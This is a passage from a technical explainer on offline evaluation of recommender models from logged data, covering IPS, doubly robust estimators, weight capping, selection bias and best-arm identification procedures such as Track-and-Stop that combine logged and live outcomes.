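In this case the normalised estimator returns 5.5%. Unlike IPS, it can't produce impossible values such as a click rate above 100%. It is biased, though Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues (2018) note in *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems* that the bias shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. For B, normalising only reduces the standard error from 0.41 to 0.40 points, because most of the noise comes from which users clicked, and normalising doesn't reduce that noise.

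The weights also provide a check that needs no rewards at all. The effective sample size,

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{(\sum_i w_i)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

is about 3,250 for B. An engineer can compute it as soon as the challenger exists, and a value this far below 100,000 is a warning that a few records dominate the estimate.

Another approach, the direct method, predicts the missing rewards. It fits a reward model $\hat r(x,a)$ to the logs, runs the challenger on the stored requests, and averages the rewards predicted for the challenger's choices. Dai and colleagues' surrogate model is a reward model of this kind. Such estimates vary little from sample to sample, but they can be badly wrong for decisions that the logging system seldom took, because the reward model had few examples of them to learn from.

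The doubly robust estimator starts from the direct method and uses the weighted records to correct it:

$$\hat v_{\text{DR}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \Big[\sum_a \pi(a \mid x_i)\,\hat r(x_i,a) + w_i\big(r_i - \hat r(x_i,a_i)\big)\Big].$$

The estimate is called doubly robust because it is unbiased if either the reward model or the weights are correct. If the reward model is exactly right, the corrections average to zero even when the weights are wrong, and if the weights are right, the corrections remove the reward model's error on average. The estimate is usually less noisy than IPS because the large weights multiply only the prediction errors, which tend to be smaller than the rewards.

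When clicks are rare, a reward model's errors on clicked records are nearly as large as the rewards. Even a perfect model would predict 0.055 for each of B's choices, and the user would then either click (1) or not (0), so the error on a clicked record would be 0.945. Perfect predictions would reduce B's variance per record only from 1.69 to 1.60. Gilotte and colleagues left the doubly robust estimator out of their comparison partly for this reason, since the expected reward in display advertising is typically around one click per thousand displays.

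Many teams therefore cap the weights, which can severely bias the estimate. With a cap of 50, each of the 300 important records counts half as much as it should, and B's expected estimate falls to 4.7%, making A appear better than B. Normalising the capped weights corrects the estimate in this example, but only because B's click rate is the same on both kinds of request. Gilotte and colleagues construct a case where normalising fails. A new recommender improves results for registered customers, who make up a tenth of the traffic and are the most valuable. The cap removes weight mainly from their records, because the recommender changes what they see. The new recommender's true value is 2.1, against 1.9 for the old system, but its capped and normalised estimate is 1.8, so the team would reject an improvement.

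### Deterministic logs, lost propensities and hidden causes

When a system always shows its first choice, there is no overlap on the requests where a challenger would show something else, but the formulas still return an estimate. On A's 900,000 deterministic requests, IPS estimates B's click rate at 3.85%, because it counts the clicks on the 70% of requests where the models agree and zero for the rest. The self-normalised estimate is 5.5%, which is correct only by chance. It is A's click rate on the requests where the two agree, and it would still be 5.5% if users never clicked on any of B's other choices. Without further assumptions, the deterministic logs show only that B's click rate lies between 3.85% and 33.85%.

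Extra assumptions can narrow that range. In *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits*, Natsubori and Ushiku (2026) consider deterministic logs, very small logs and new actions that the old system never took. They propose using logs from other hospitals, countries or groups of users where those actions did occur. The less the two populations resemble each other, the weaker this evidence is.

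Large systems often cannot supply the propensities either. Malmir, Radwan and colleagues (2026), a team at Meta, explain in *Beyond IPS* that auctions, audience targeting, caching and business rules alter the ranking model's output before an advertisement reaches a user. The logs don't record these steps, so nobody knows how likely a given advertisement was to appear. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) report the same difficulty with Airbnb's search results in *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking*. Their offline evaluation takes only an hour or two, but they consider it too inaccurate to choose candidates for A/B tests.

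Malmir and colleagues estimate the weights instead. They run every candidate on the stored requests and train a classifier to predict whether a pair of user and advertisement came from the logs or from one of the candidates. If the classifier estimates that a pair is three times as likely to come from candidate B as from the logs, that pair gets weight 3. This makes up for the missing propensities, but a pair that never occurred in the logs still has no reward to weight.

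Hidden confounding is harder to notice. Suppose a music service shows a jazz album on 10% of requests. Half of the users have just searched for jazz, and the system shows them the album 18% of the time, against 2% for everyone else. The logs contain neither the search nor the adjusted probability. Those who searched click on the album 10% of the time and the others 2%, so a model that always showed it would get a click rate of 6%. An analyst who divides by the overall propensity of 0.1 gets

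$$0.5 \times \frac{0.18}{0.1} \times 10\% + 0.5 \times \frac{0.02}{0.1} \times 2\% = 9.2\%.$$

More logs would only make the wrong answer look more certain. If the system had stored the probability it actually used, 0.18 or 0.02, IPS would give 6% even without any record of the search. Saving propensities at the moment of decision is therefore much safer than reconstructing them later. Even perfect logs describe past users, whose behaviour may have changed since.

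### Picking the highest of many estimates

An estimator can be unbiased for every candidate and still exaggerate the value of the one that a team selects. Suppose ten challengers are all exactly as good as A, with a true click rate of 5.0%, and each disagrees with A on 30% of requests in its own way. Each estimate from the randomised logs has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the apparent winner scores about

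$$5.0 + 1.54 \times 0.4 \approx 5.6\%.$$

That is higher than B's true click rate, even though none of the ten challengers is better than the incumbent. With a hundred such challengers, the winner's score would average about 6.0%.

The team can avoid selection bias in the winner's estimated click rate by picking the winner on one half of the logs and estimating its click rate on the other half. This doesn't improve the choice itself, which now rests on only half the data. A more cautious rule ranks candidates by the lower end of a confidence interval. *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds* (2025) tests selection by confidence bounds that adapt to the variance of each estimate. On synthetic data with 48 candidates, the paper's own bound performed best or was statistically indistinguishable from the best in every case.

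A cautious rule that compares models by their lower bounds favours those that resemble the incumbent. With an estimate of 5.5% and a standard error of 0.41, B's one-sided 95% lower bound is 4.8%. A's is almost 5.0%, because its rate was measured directly on a million requests. The rule would keep A, which is reasonable if a launch must follow directly from the logs. But the rule is a poor way to choose models for a live test, because there the team wants to find uncertain but promising candidates.

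Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) prove in *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* that, in the worst case, choosing the best model cannot require much less data than estimating a model's value, even though choosing depends only on the models' order. Their proof uses a selection method to estimate a model's value. The method chooses between the model and an artificial alternative with a known reward of, say, 5. If it picks the model, they raise the alternative's reward to 7, and otherwise they lower it to 3. Repeating this closes in on the model's value, so a selection method that needed much less data than evaluation could itself be used to evaluate models with less data.

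In reinforcement learning, a model makes a sequence of decisions, and each affects the next. With $A$ possible actions and $H$ steps, finding a model within $\varepsilon$ of the best can require on the order of $A^{H-1}/\varepsilon^2$ logged episodes. A recommender that makes one decision per request has $H = 1$, so the exponential factor disappears and choosing a recommender is much easier than choosing a game-playing agent. In an illustration with Atari games, a standard evaluation method did a poor job of ranking 90 trained agents, even though the logs came from datasets meant to be suitable for learning.

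Liu and colleagues also show that comparing $K$ candidates adds an error of order only $\sqrt{\ln K / n}$, which they call negligible when $n$ is much larger than $K$. But in the recommender example, the logs are equivalent to about 3,100 live requests, not 100,000, and the exaggeration for ten candidates already exceeds the gap the team hopes to find.

### Estimating the difference between two models

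Two models evaluated on the same logs share some of their errors, just as two weather models scored on the same days do. In general,

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat v_B - \hat v_A) = \operatorname{Var}(\hat v_B) + \operatorname{Var}(\hat v_A) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(\hat v_B, \hat v_A).$$

Jeunen and Ustimenko point out that the difference is easier to estimate than B's own value whenever $\operatorname{Var}(\hat v_A)$ is less than twice the covariance. They estimate it directly:

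$$\hat v_\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{\pi_B(a_i \mid x_i) - \pi_A(a_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i \mid x_i)}\, r_i.$$

Requests on which the models agree have a numerator of zero and drop out, taking their noise with them.

This effect explains why logs beat an A/B test in the simulation mentioned earlier. Konishi and colleagues compared two fairly similar algorithms in 10,000 simulated trials. The A/B test measured each algorithm more precisely, yet it picked the worse one in 27.5% of trials, against 9.1% for IPS on shared logs. In most of its mistakes, the A/B test had overestimated the worse algorithm and underestimated the better one, which rarely happens when both are evaluated on the same data. The simulation favoured the logs, however, because the propensities were exact and the second algorithm resembled the one that had produced the data.

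Pairing helps very little for A and B. The requests on which they agree contribute only a small part of the noise, so the variance per record falls from 1.69 for B's own click rate to 1.66 for the difference. The 300 records with weight 100 are still the main source of noise.

Pairing is far more useful when both models' choices appear often in the log, as they do in an A/B test. In *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation*, Jeunen (2026) treats the random assignment of users as a logging rule that mixes the two models. He proves that the variance of the resulting estimate of the difference is never higher than that of the usual comparison of averages, and is lower whenever the models share some noisy decisions. *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) also found large gains for similar models, using a method that reduces to the ordinary comparison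 when there is no useful overlap. In an evenly split test of A and B, dropping the 70% of requests on which they agree would cut the variance by nearly three quarters. This assumes that the models differ only in the items they show. If B also responds more slowly, users may react differently to the same item, and the requests on which the models agree would then help measure the difference.

### Offline rankings against live results

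The surest way to judge these estimators is to apply them to models that a company has also tested live. In 2018, Gilotte and colleagues at the advertising company Criteo used the control group's logs alone to predict the results of 39 past A/B tests of recommenders, covering a few hundred billion recommendations. Uncapped IPS was useless because its intervals were always too wide to show which recommender was better. No cap was satisfactory in theory either. In one test they examined closely, the cap had to be below about $10^2$ for an acceptable variance and above about $10^{23}$ for a provably small bias.

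With weights capped at 100, plain IPS had a correlation of −0.15 with the live gains and missed 64% of the real improvements. Normalising the capped weights raised the correlation to 0.24. Normalising them separately for each request, which addresses the problem of the registered customers, raised it to 0.49 and cut the missed improvements to 16%. Even then, only 56% of the predicted improvements were real. Criteo could accept that, since a false alarm leads to one unnecessary A/B test, while a missed improvement may never reach users. The comparison was also easier than real use would be, because the logs came from the same weeks as the live results and behaviour had no time to change.

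Spotify had a smaller set of possible decisions, about 200 playlists plus the user's recent listening. In *Offline Evaluation to Make Decisions About Playlist Recommendation Algorithms*, Gruson, Chandar and colleagues (2019) ranked 12 recommenders using 1.34 million logged records and compared the ranking with live tests from the summer of 2018. Twelve recommenders form 66 pairs, and the live results were precise enough to separate all but one. A random ranking would put about 33 pairs in the right order. Capped IPS got 44 or 47 right, depending on the cap. With normalisation and a high cap, it got 54 right and placed the two best recommenders in the top two, but in reverse order. A small log of 6,285 sessions with fully shuffled playlists gave 46 correct pairs.

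Without normalisation, the top-ranked recommender had an estimated success rate 2.6 times the baseline's. In the live test, its rate was 1.38 times the baseline's and it came fourth from the bottom. Chance alone, which exaggerated the maximum in the previous calculation, doesn't explain this result, because the same recommender came first again with a much lower cap, when the intervals were so narrow that most differences seemed significant. Choosing the highest estimate favours candidates whose estimates are biased upward as well as those that were lucky, and a narrow interval doesn't rule out bias. Gruson and colleagues recommend simulating the offline ranking many times and sending several likely winners to live tests. In their normalised results, the five best recommenders were all among the candidates statistically tied with the leader.

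The most recent comparison, from Meta in October 2026, is less encouraging. Malmir and colleagues tried to identify the best of five advertising models that had each served a share of live traffic. They drew 50 random subsamples of the data and counted how often each method picked the right model. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. They also ran simulations with up to six candidates. For some methods, they trained the reward model with extra weight on the kinds of ads the candidates would show.

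| Method | Right winner, simulation with low overlap | Right winner, live traffic | Average error in click rate, live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPS with estimated weights | 60% | 24% | 4.1% |
| Reward model alone | 67% | 36% | 14.1% |
| Reweighted reward model alone | 81% | 40% | 11.6% |
| Doubly robust | 82% | 38% | 1.9% |
| Doubly robust, reweighted | 90% | 44% | 2.0% |

The reward models alone had the largest errors but led to better choices than IPS. An error that raises all five estimates equally leaves their order unchanged, whereas the noise in IPS affects each candidate's estimate differently. A team that judged methods by the accuracy of their estimates would therefore have rejected some that led to better choices.

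The success rates on live traffic are low partly because the leading models were almost equally good. With the reweighted reward model, the estimated winner led the runner-up by 0.15% on average, and the two swapped places in 24 of the 50 subsamples. Choosing the wrong one would make little difference to the reward. The percentages also come from repeated samples of a single comparison among five models, so they are weak evidence of how the methods would rank at another company or even in Meta's next test.

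Compared with these results, Criteo's best correlation of 0.49 looks respectable. Zhang and colleagues report that a much more direct method had a correlation of only 0.65 with A/B results over 30 experiments at Airbnb. The method runs both ranking models on every live search, shows the user one of the two lists, and checks where the other model ranked whatever the user booked. A/B results are also noisy, which limits how closely any method can match them.

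Malmir and colleagues also propose a rule for deciding when logs are enough. If every estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, the model with the highest estimate is at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the best one, because the worst case is that the chosen model is overestimated by $\varepsilon$ and the best is underestimated by $\varepsilon$. With unlimited logs and a perfect reward model wherever the logs provide support, errors remain only for choices that the logging system made rarely or never. If $\mu$ is the largest share of such choices for any candidate and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the simple regret is at most $2\mu$. Under this rule, the team should rely on the logs only if it can tolerate a loss that large. To risk no more than half a percentage point of click rate, it would need $\mu$ to be at most 0.25%. The rule is very conservative, since it allows for users clicking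 on all of the unsupported items or on none. But B makes poorly supported choices on 30% of requests, so even a much less strict version would require a live test of B.

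## How much live testing is needed when the logs are sound

The engineers who built B now have to decide how long to test it on live users. Their logs can shorten the test, and the saving depends mainly on whose decisions the logs contain. Suppose for now that the logs are sound, meaning that each model's mean reward was the same when the system recorded it as it is today. (Logs that fail this condition need other methods, and so do rewards that change during the test.)

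### A fixed A/B test

To plan an ordinary A/B test, a team chooses two error rates and the smallest gap it wants to detect. By convention, the test may report a difference between two equally good models 5% of the time, and it should detect the chosen gap 80% of the time. Statisticians call the second figure the power. If the rewards have variance $\sigma^2$ and the gap is $\Delta$, each model must serve

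$$n = \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2} \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

requests. The 1.96 comes from the 5% error rate, split between the two directions, and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For A and B, $\sigma^2 = 0.05 \times 0.95 = 0.0475$ and $\Delta = 0.005$, so each model needs about 30,400 requests, or 60,800 in all. (Using B's own variance and the unrounded constant gives 31,200 each.)

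Small improvements take a very large number of requests to detect, because the number required is inversely proportional to the square of the gap. A relative gain of 0.25%, like the one in *Click A, Buy B*, would be a gap of 0.0125 percentage points on A's click rate. For a gap that size, the formula gives 48.6 million requests per model.

With two models and no logs, a team can't do much better than split the traffic evenly. Kaufmann and colleagues show that, for normally distributed rewards, the best split is proportional to the rewards' standard deviations, which gives A 49% of the traffic and B 51%. For yes-or-no rewards and a fixed number of requests, Wang, Ariu and Proutiere (2023) proved in *On Universally Optimal Algorithms for A/B Testing* that any algorithm that does at least as well as an even split for every pair of click rates does no better for any pair.

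Kaufmann and colleagues show that stopping early also loses its advantage over a fixed test when the models' click rates are unknown. If the team knew that one model had a click rate of 5.0% and the other 5.5%, but not which was which, the best sequential test would need on average about a quarter as many requests as a fixed test with the same small error probability.

### LUCB and Track-and-Stop

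A fixed-confidence procedure needs no estimate of the gap in advance, since it keeps testing until the evidence is strong enough. One of the simplest is LUCB, named after the lower and upper confidence bounds that it keeps for each model. In the version described by Yang, Tan and Cheung (2025), in *Best Arm Identification with Possibly Biased Offline Data*, adjusted here for the variance of the rewards, the bounds for model $a$ are

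$$\hat\mu_a \pm \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(Kt/\delta)}{N_a}},$$

where $\hat\mu_a$ is its average reward so far, $N_a$ the number of requests it has served, $K$ the number of models, $t$ the current round and $\delta$ the permitted error probability. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Serve one request with each model.
2. Find the leader, the model with the highest average.
3. Among the other models, find the one with the highest upper bound. This is the rival that could most plausibly overtake the leader.
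4. If the leader's lower bound is above the rival's upper bound, stop and recommend the leader.
5. Otherwise, serve one request with each of the two, update the bounds and return to step 2.

With two models, LUCB always serves both, so it amounts to an A/B test with a stopping rule. At an error probability of 5%, it would stop for A and B after roughly 256,000 requests per model, more than eight times as many as in the fixed test. This is partly because the bounds must hold however often the procedure checks them, which is why $t$ appears in the formula. LUCB also continues until the two intervals no longer overlap, which doubles the number of requests to guard against the very unlikely case that A is overestimated and B underestimated by the full margin at once.

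*Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence* (Garivier and Kaufmann, 2016) introduced Track-and-Stop, which avoids this waste by testing the difference directly. It also calculates how much traffic to send to each model. If a third model, C, has a click rate of 4.5%, the most efficient split sends 47% of requests to B, 46% to A and 7% to C, because a clearly worse model takes few trials to rule out.

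Nobody knows these proportions at the start, so the algorithm estimates them as it goes. After each request, it treats the current averages as the true click rates and calculates the best division of requests for those rates. It then serves the next request with the model that is furthest behind its share. If any model has served fewer than $\sqrt{t} - K/2$ requests, the algorithm instead serves the next request with the least-used model, so that a good model with unlucky early results still gets tested.

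To decide when to stop, Track-and-Stop compares the leader $a$ with every other model $b$. With a normal approximation, the evidence that $a$ is better than $b$ is

$$Z_{a,b} = \frac{N_a N_b}{N_a+N_b}\cdot\frac{(\hat\mu_a-\hat\mu_b)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The algorithm stops when this number exceeds a threshold for every $b$. For yes-or-no rewards, Garivier and Kaufmann prove that a threshold of $\ln(2t(K-1)/\delta)$ keeps the error probability below $\delta$. With A and B, this threshold requires about 122,000 requests per model. They also suggest a lower threshold, $\ln((\ln t+1)/\delta)$, which is unproven but was still stricter than necessary in their simulations. It would reduce the requirement to about 42,000 requests per model.

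Garivier and Kaufmann report that, at an error probability of 10%, Track-and-Stop needed about half as many samples as competing algorithms. Much of this gain comes from its stopping rule. A simpler algorithm, which serves the remaining models equally often and drops the losers, came close to Track-and-Stop when it used the same measure of evidence.

### Sequential halving

When the number of live requests is fixed, a team can use sequential halving, which Karnin, Koren and Somekh introduced in 2013. It divides the requests equally among several rounds, splits each round's requests equally among the remaining models, and drops the worse half of the models after each round. With eight candidates and 60,000 requests, there are three rounds of 20,000. The eight models first serve 2,500 requests each, the best four then serve 5,000 each, and the last two serve 10,000 each. The team chooses the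 model that performs better in the final round.

Halving concentrates requests on the hardest comparisons, but the first round has little data on each model. Suppose B competes with seven models that all have A's click rate of 5.0%. B has a 16% chance of being eliminated in the first round and wins overall about 72% of the time, if each round counts only its own clicks. Giving each of the eight models 7,500 requests would pick B about 70% of the time, so halving gains almost nothing here. It does much better when some candidates are clearly poor, because it soon stops sending them requests.

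Wang and colleagues found that an even split can beat Successive Rejects, a related method that drops one arm at a time. Theory offers less guidance for a fixed budget than for fixed confidence. *Open Problem* (2023) explains that Track-and-Stop settled how many samples fixed-confidence identification needs when $\delta$ is small, and poses the fixed-budget counterpart as an open question.

### Counting logged and live outcomes together

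None of these procedures yet uses the logs. Agrawal and colleagues derived a lower bound on how many live requests any fixed-confidence procedure needs when it has them. Call the best model 1, and let $N_a^o$ be the expected number of logged outcomes for model $a$ and $N_a$ its number of live requests. The bound is the smallest total $\sum_a N_a$ that satisfies, for every other model $a$,

$$\min_x\Big[(N_1^o+N_1)\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu_1,x) + (N_a^o+N_a)\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu_a,x)\Big] \ge \ln\frac{1}{2.4\,\delta}.$$

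Here $\mathrm{KL}(\mu,x)$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much evidence one outcome provides on average against a click rate of $x$ when the true rate is $\mu$. To meet the condition, the data must rule out the possibility that any rival model $a$ has the same click rate $x$ as the best model. The formula takes the value of $x$ that fits the data best and requires the total evidence against it to reach a fixed level, counting logged and live outcomes equally. For $\delta = 0.05$, that level is 2.12, or odds of about 8 to 1.

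For two models, the normal approximation replaces $\mathrm{KL}(\mu,x)$ with $(\mu-x)^2/2\sigma^2$. The best-fitting $x$ is then the average of the two click rates, weighted by the number of outcomes. If $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the combined counts of logged and live outcomes, the condition becomes

$$\frac{n_A\,n_B}{n_A+n_B} \ge \frac{2\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}\ln\frac{1}{2.4\,\delta} = 3{,}800 \times 2.12 \approx 8{,}060.$$

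Without logs, the cheapest solution is to serve about 16,100 requests with each model, or 32,200 in all. Logs on A reduce this number as follows:

| Logged outcomes for A | Live requests for A | Live requests for B | Live requests in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16,100 | 16,100 | 32,200 |
| 10,000 | 6,100 | 16,100 | 22,200 |
| 20,000 | 0 | 13,500 | 13,500 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 8,800 | 8,800 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 8,100 | 8,100 |

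The first 10,000 logged outcomes each save one live request. But going from 100,000 to a million saves fewer than 700 requests, and unlimited logs would save only about 65 more. Once A's click rate is known almost exactly, all the remaining uncertainty is about B, and no amount of data on A can reduce it. In general, each rival needs at least

$$\frac{\ln(1/2.4\delta)}{\mathrm{KL}(\mu_a,\mu_1)}$$

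outcomes of its own, and the best model needs a similar minimum. A company that has run the same incumbent for ten years therefore has little advantage over one that has run it for a few weeks, if neither has ever shown users what a new challenger would choose.

Data about B's own choices is far more useful. After reweighting, the 100,000 randomised requests are equivalent to 3,100 outcomes for B. Counting these reduces the number of live requests needed from 8,100 to about 5,000. If the choices had been uniformly random, the requests would be equivalent to about 8,600 outcomes, and no live test would be needed under the bound.

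The calculation is more complicated with three or more models. A test without logs gives the best model extra traffic because its outcomes help in every comparison. If the logs already rule out most of its rivals, that extra traffic is no longer worthwhile, and a larger share should go to the remaining rivals. One of them may then need live requests even though it already has more logged outcomes than it would have needed in a test without logs.

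### Why a real test takes longer

These figures are lower bounds that no practical procedure reaches at an error probability $\delta$ of 5%. Track-and-Stop approaches them only as $\delta$ approaches zero. At 5%, the extra terms in its proven threshold are much larger than the 2.12 in the bound, so it needs about 244,000 requests for A and B, compared with the lower bound of 32,200.

The figure of 5,000 is less reliable than the others because the theorem applies to independent outcomes from B itself, and reweighted records are not true samples of B. The reweighted estimate also depends mainly on about 16 clicks, so the normal approximation is rough.

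The floor also can't be compared directly with the 60,800 requests of the A/B test, because the two figures correspond to different guarantees. The A/B test limits false alarms when the models are equal and has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of half a point. If it finds no significant difference, it doesn't select a model. A fixed-confidence procedure always selects one when it stops, and it must be right 95% of the time for every possible gap, including gaps much smaller than half a point, which takes more requests. If the team were sure that the gap was at least half a point, it could run a fixed test with about 10,300 requests per model, choose the model with more clicks, and be right 95% of the time. That total of 20,600 requests is below the floor of 32,200, but the test would be wrong far more often if the gap turned out to be a tenth of a point.

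Unlike a fixed-confidence procedure, the A/B test also ends on schedule if two models tie for best. *Optimal Best-Arm Identification under Fixed Confidence with Multiple Optima* (2025) adapts Track-and-Stop to ties, but it assumes the team knows how many models share first place. Accepting any model within a small margin of the best is more practical, though Agrawal and colleagues note that the theory is considerably harder.

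Logs on A help an ordinary test in much the same way. If its planners treat A's click rate as known, only B's average is uncertain. This halves the variance of the difference, so B needs half as many requests, and A needs no live requests. The test then takes $8\sigma^2/\Delta^2 = 15{,}200$ requests, all on B, a quarter of the original 60,800. Because no live users see A during the test, the comparison depends entirely on A's click rate not having changed since it was logged.

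### Track-and-Stop with logs

Agrawal and colleagues also adapted Track-and-Stop to use logs. Their algorithm serves each model once, then computes every average from the logged and live outcomes together. To limit computation, it solves the optimisation problem behind the lower bound only about $\sqrt{T}$ times in $T$ requests, using the current averages in place of the true means. The solution gives the number of further live requests for each model, which the algorithm converts into target shares. At each request, it picks the model with the highest ratio of target share to live requests served so far. It also occasionally serves all the models equally for a short while.

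A model's target can be zero, unlike in a purely live test. With A's million outcomes, the algorithm would send nearly all of the live traffic to B. The algorithm stops when the combined evidence for the leader exceeds a threshold in every comparison. Agrawal and colleagues prove that its error probability stays below $\delta$ and that its total number of samples matches the lower bound as $\delta$ approaches zero, except when the logs for some model are almost exactly sufficient.

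At an error probability of 5%, however, the threshold in the proof is about 30, compared with 2.12 in the lower bound. For A and B, the algorithm would need roughly 450,000 live requests without logs and 129,000 with them. The logs shorten the live test by more than two thirds, but it is still about twice as large as the ordinary A/B test without logs. A team that can name the smallest gap it cares about would do better to run a fixed-size test and take A's click rate from the logs. The adaptive algorithm is more attractive when there are many candidates or when a wrong choice would do serious harm.

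In their simulations, Agrawal and colleagues used 3 and 10 arms with normally distributed rewards of variance 1. The best arm had a mean of 0.5 and the others 0.4, and $\delta$ was 0.001. One set of logs covered all the arms equally, and another covered every arm except the best. In both cases, more logged data reduced the number of live samples needed. The second case resembles a company testing a promising new challenger, because the logs cover only the competing models and can't be used alone to determine that the challenger is best.

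They also compared the algorithm with a version of LUCB that includes logged outcomes in its averages. With ten arms, yes-or-no rewards and an error probability of 5%, LUCB needed roughly ten or more times as many live samples, compared with a factor of two in the earlier experiments without logs. LUCB may have been at a disadvantage, because in at least one of the two experiments its bounds came from Hoeffding's inequality, which ignores the variance of the rewards. The two best arms also differed by 15 percentage points, far more than the differences most live tests have to detect.

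### Artificial replay

An algorithm can also use logs without any change to its own rules. *Artificial Replay* (Banerjee, Sinclair and colleagues, 2022) proposes pairing an ordinary bandit algorithm with a program that checks the logs before using the live system. When the algorithm picks a model, the program looks for an unused logged outcome for that model. If it finds one, it passes the outcome to the algorithm, marks it as used and lets the algorithm choose again. If none is left, a live user sees the model's decision.

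The simplest way to use the logs is to load them all into the algorithm at the start. Banerjee and colleagues point out that a recommender may have billions of records, many of them about plainly poor options. Artificial replay reads a record about an arm only when the algorithm chooses that arm. They prove that it has exactly the same distribution of regret as loading everything if the algorithm satisfies "independence of irrelevant data", which means that when it is about to choose one arm, more data about the other arms doesn't change its choice. UCB meets this condition after a small modification that lets an arm's upper bound fall but never rise, so extra data can't make the other arms more attractive. Thompson sampling doesn't meet the condition, but replay still saved computing time and storage with it in their experiments.

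For best-arm identification, Agrawal and colleagues prove that replay can waste half of the live test. Suppose the logs contain unlimited outcomes for A and none for B, and the base algorithm is the best available for a test without logs. That algorithm collects equal numbers of outcomes from the two models. In the recommender example, it would take 16,100 outcomes for A from the logs and serve 16,100 live requests with B before it had enough evidence. An algorithm that used all of A's outcomes from the start would need only about 8,060 live requests with B.

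The two results are compatible because they concern different aims. Keeping regret low only requires choosing which model to serve next, and extra data about a model that already looks inferior may not change that choice. Identifying the best model requires measuring the difference between A and B, and every additional outcome for A makes that measurement more precise. Agrawal and colleagues conjecture that no single base algorithm would make replay optimal for all logs.

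### A guarantee for every possible log

The 95% guarantee in these results is an average over the randomness in both the logs and the live test. But a team has only one set of logs, which may be misleading by chance even if the system recorded it correctly.

Suppose B gets 8 clicks instead of 16 in the 300 records with weight 100. This happens in fewer than 2% of logs and reduces B's estimated click rate to about 4.7%, below A's. The team then serves 5,000 live requests with B, adds the logs as if they were 3,100 further requests, and picks the model with the higher average. Over all possible logs, this rule wrongly rejects B about 2.4% of the time. With this unlucky log, it does so about 19% of the time, and the team cannot tell that its log is unlucky.

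A cautious team might therefore demand a procedure that is right at least 95% of the time for every possible log, including misleading ones. Agrawal and colleagues prove that such a procedure needs at least as many live requests as one with no logs. Justifying a choice requires outcomes that would be unlikely if another model were the best. Under the stricter guarantee, the log's contents are fixed in advance, so their probability is the same whichever model is best, and only the live outcomes can provide evidence about which one is.

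Using logs to shorten a test therefore means accepting the weaker guarantee. The risk is much greater for B than for A, where it is slight because a million outcomes determine the click rate to within a few hundredths of a percentage point. The risk also accumulates if a company uses the same log in several tests, because a log that is unrepresentative by chance can skew all of them in the same direction.

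### Logs and regret

If the aim is low regret, logs about the worse models are the ones that reduce live testing. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that any algorithm that performs well on every bandit problem must, over a long run of $T$ requests, use each inferior model $a$ at least about $\ln T/\mathrm{KL}(\mu_a,\mu^*)$ times. Agrawal and colleagues show that logged outcomes count towards this number. If the logs already contain enough outcomes for an inferior model, the theorem requires no live ones.

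Shivaswamy and Joachims, in *Multi-armed Bandit Problems with History* (2012), had already shown that algorithms can exploit this. With an amount of history that grows like $\ln T$, the regret stops growing like $\ln T$ and stays below a constant. Their algorithm HUCB1 is a version of UCB that includes the logged outcomes in each arm's average and count. Agrawal and colleagues analyse a close relative, which always serves the model with the highest value of

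$$\hat\mu_a + \sqrt{\frac{4\ln t}{N_a^o+N_a}}.$$

A model with many logged outcomes starts with a small exploration bonus. For normally distributed rewards with variance 1, the logarithmic part of the regret disappears once every inferior model has about $8\ln T/\Delta_a^2$ logged outcomes, where $T$ is the number of live rounds and $\Delta_a$ is the difference between the best model's mean reward and model $a$'s.

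Adjusted for the variance of clicks, this comes to about 245,000 outcomes for A over the next ten million requests. Doubling the period to twenty million requests adds only about 10,500. A already has a million logged outcomes, which is more than enough, so if B is better, the algorithm will hardly need to test A again.

If B is worse, the same logs barely help. With a click rate of 4.5% for B, the bound of Lai and Robbins implies that B must receive about 59,000 of ten million live requests, losing roughly 300 clicks, however much data the company has about A. Kaufmann and Garivier warn against reading these figures too literally. The theorem applies to periods so long that any reasonable algorithm has already found the best arm, and in experiments over shorter periods the regret is often much lower.

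## What can be guaranteed when the logs are biased

Logs are biased if a model's mean reward has changed since the system recorded them. If shoppers click more in December than in February, for example, a model's December record overstates its February reward. The users may also be different. Cheung and Lyu (2024), in *Leveraging (Biased) Information*, mention a company that launches a product in Singapore and has past sales data from the United States. If engineers have retrained the model, the log describes the old version. Market conditions can also change, even if the model and users stay the same. Zhang, Zhu and Xie (2025), in *Contextual Online Pricing with (Biased) Offline Data*, point out that competitors' moves, product upgrades and the economy make old iPhone pricing data a poor guide to current demand. Wrong propensities bias an estimate in the same way, as in the jazz example.

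### Last month's incumbent against today's challenger

The shortest test in the previous section took 15,200 live requests because it served only B and used A's click rate from the logs. Medical researchers call this a comparison with historical controls. They compare patients who receive a new drug now with patients who received the old one earlier. This requires fewer new patients, but any difference between the two periods counts as a difference between the treatments.

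Suppose that A's click rate today is still 5.0% and B's is 5.5%, but that A's million logged requests come from December, when its click rate was 5.6%. B would then look slightly worse than A, and the test would find B significantly better less than 1% of the time, instead of 80%. If the logs came from a slow month in which A's click rate was 4.4%, a challenger as good as A would appear significantly better about 92% of the time. More live requests would make the estimate of B's click rate more precise but would not correct the error in A's.

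Keeping A live in parallel removes this error. Both models then serve requests on the same days, so a change that raises or lowers both click rates by the same amount cancels out when the team subtracts one rate from the other. If the season multiplies both rates by the same factor, the gap changes size but the better model stays ahead. The parallel test needs 60,800 requests instead of 15,200. It also can't correct for changes that affect the two models differently after it ends. If B is better than A only at recommending gifts, a December test will favour B, and the result may not hold in February.

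### Two situations with identical logs

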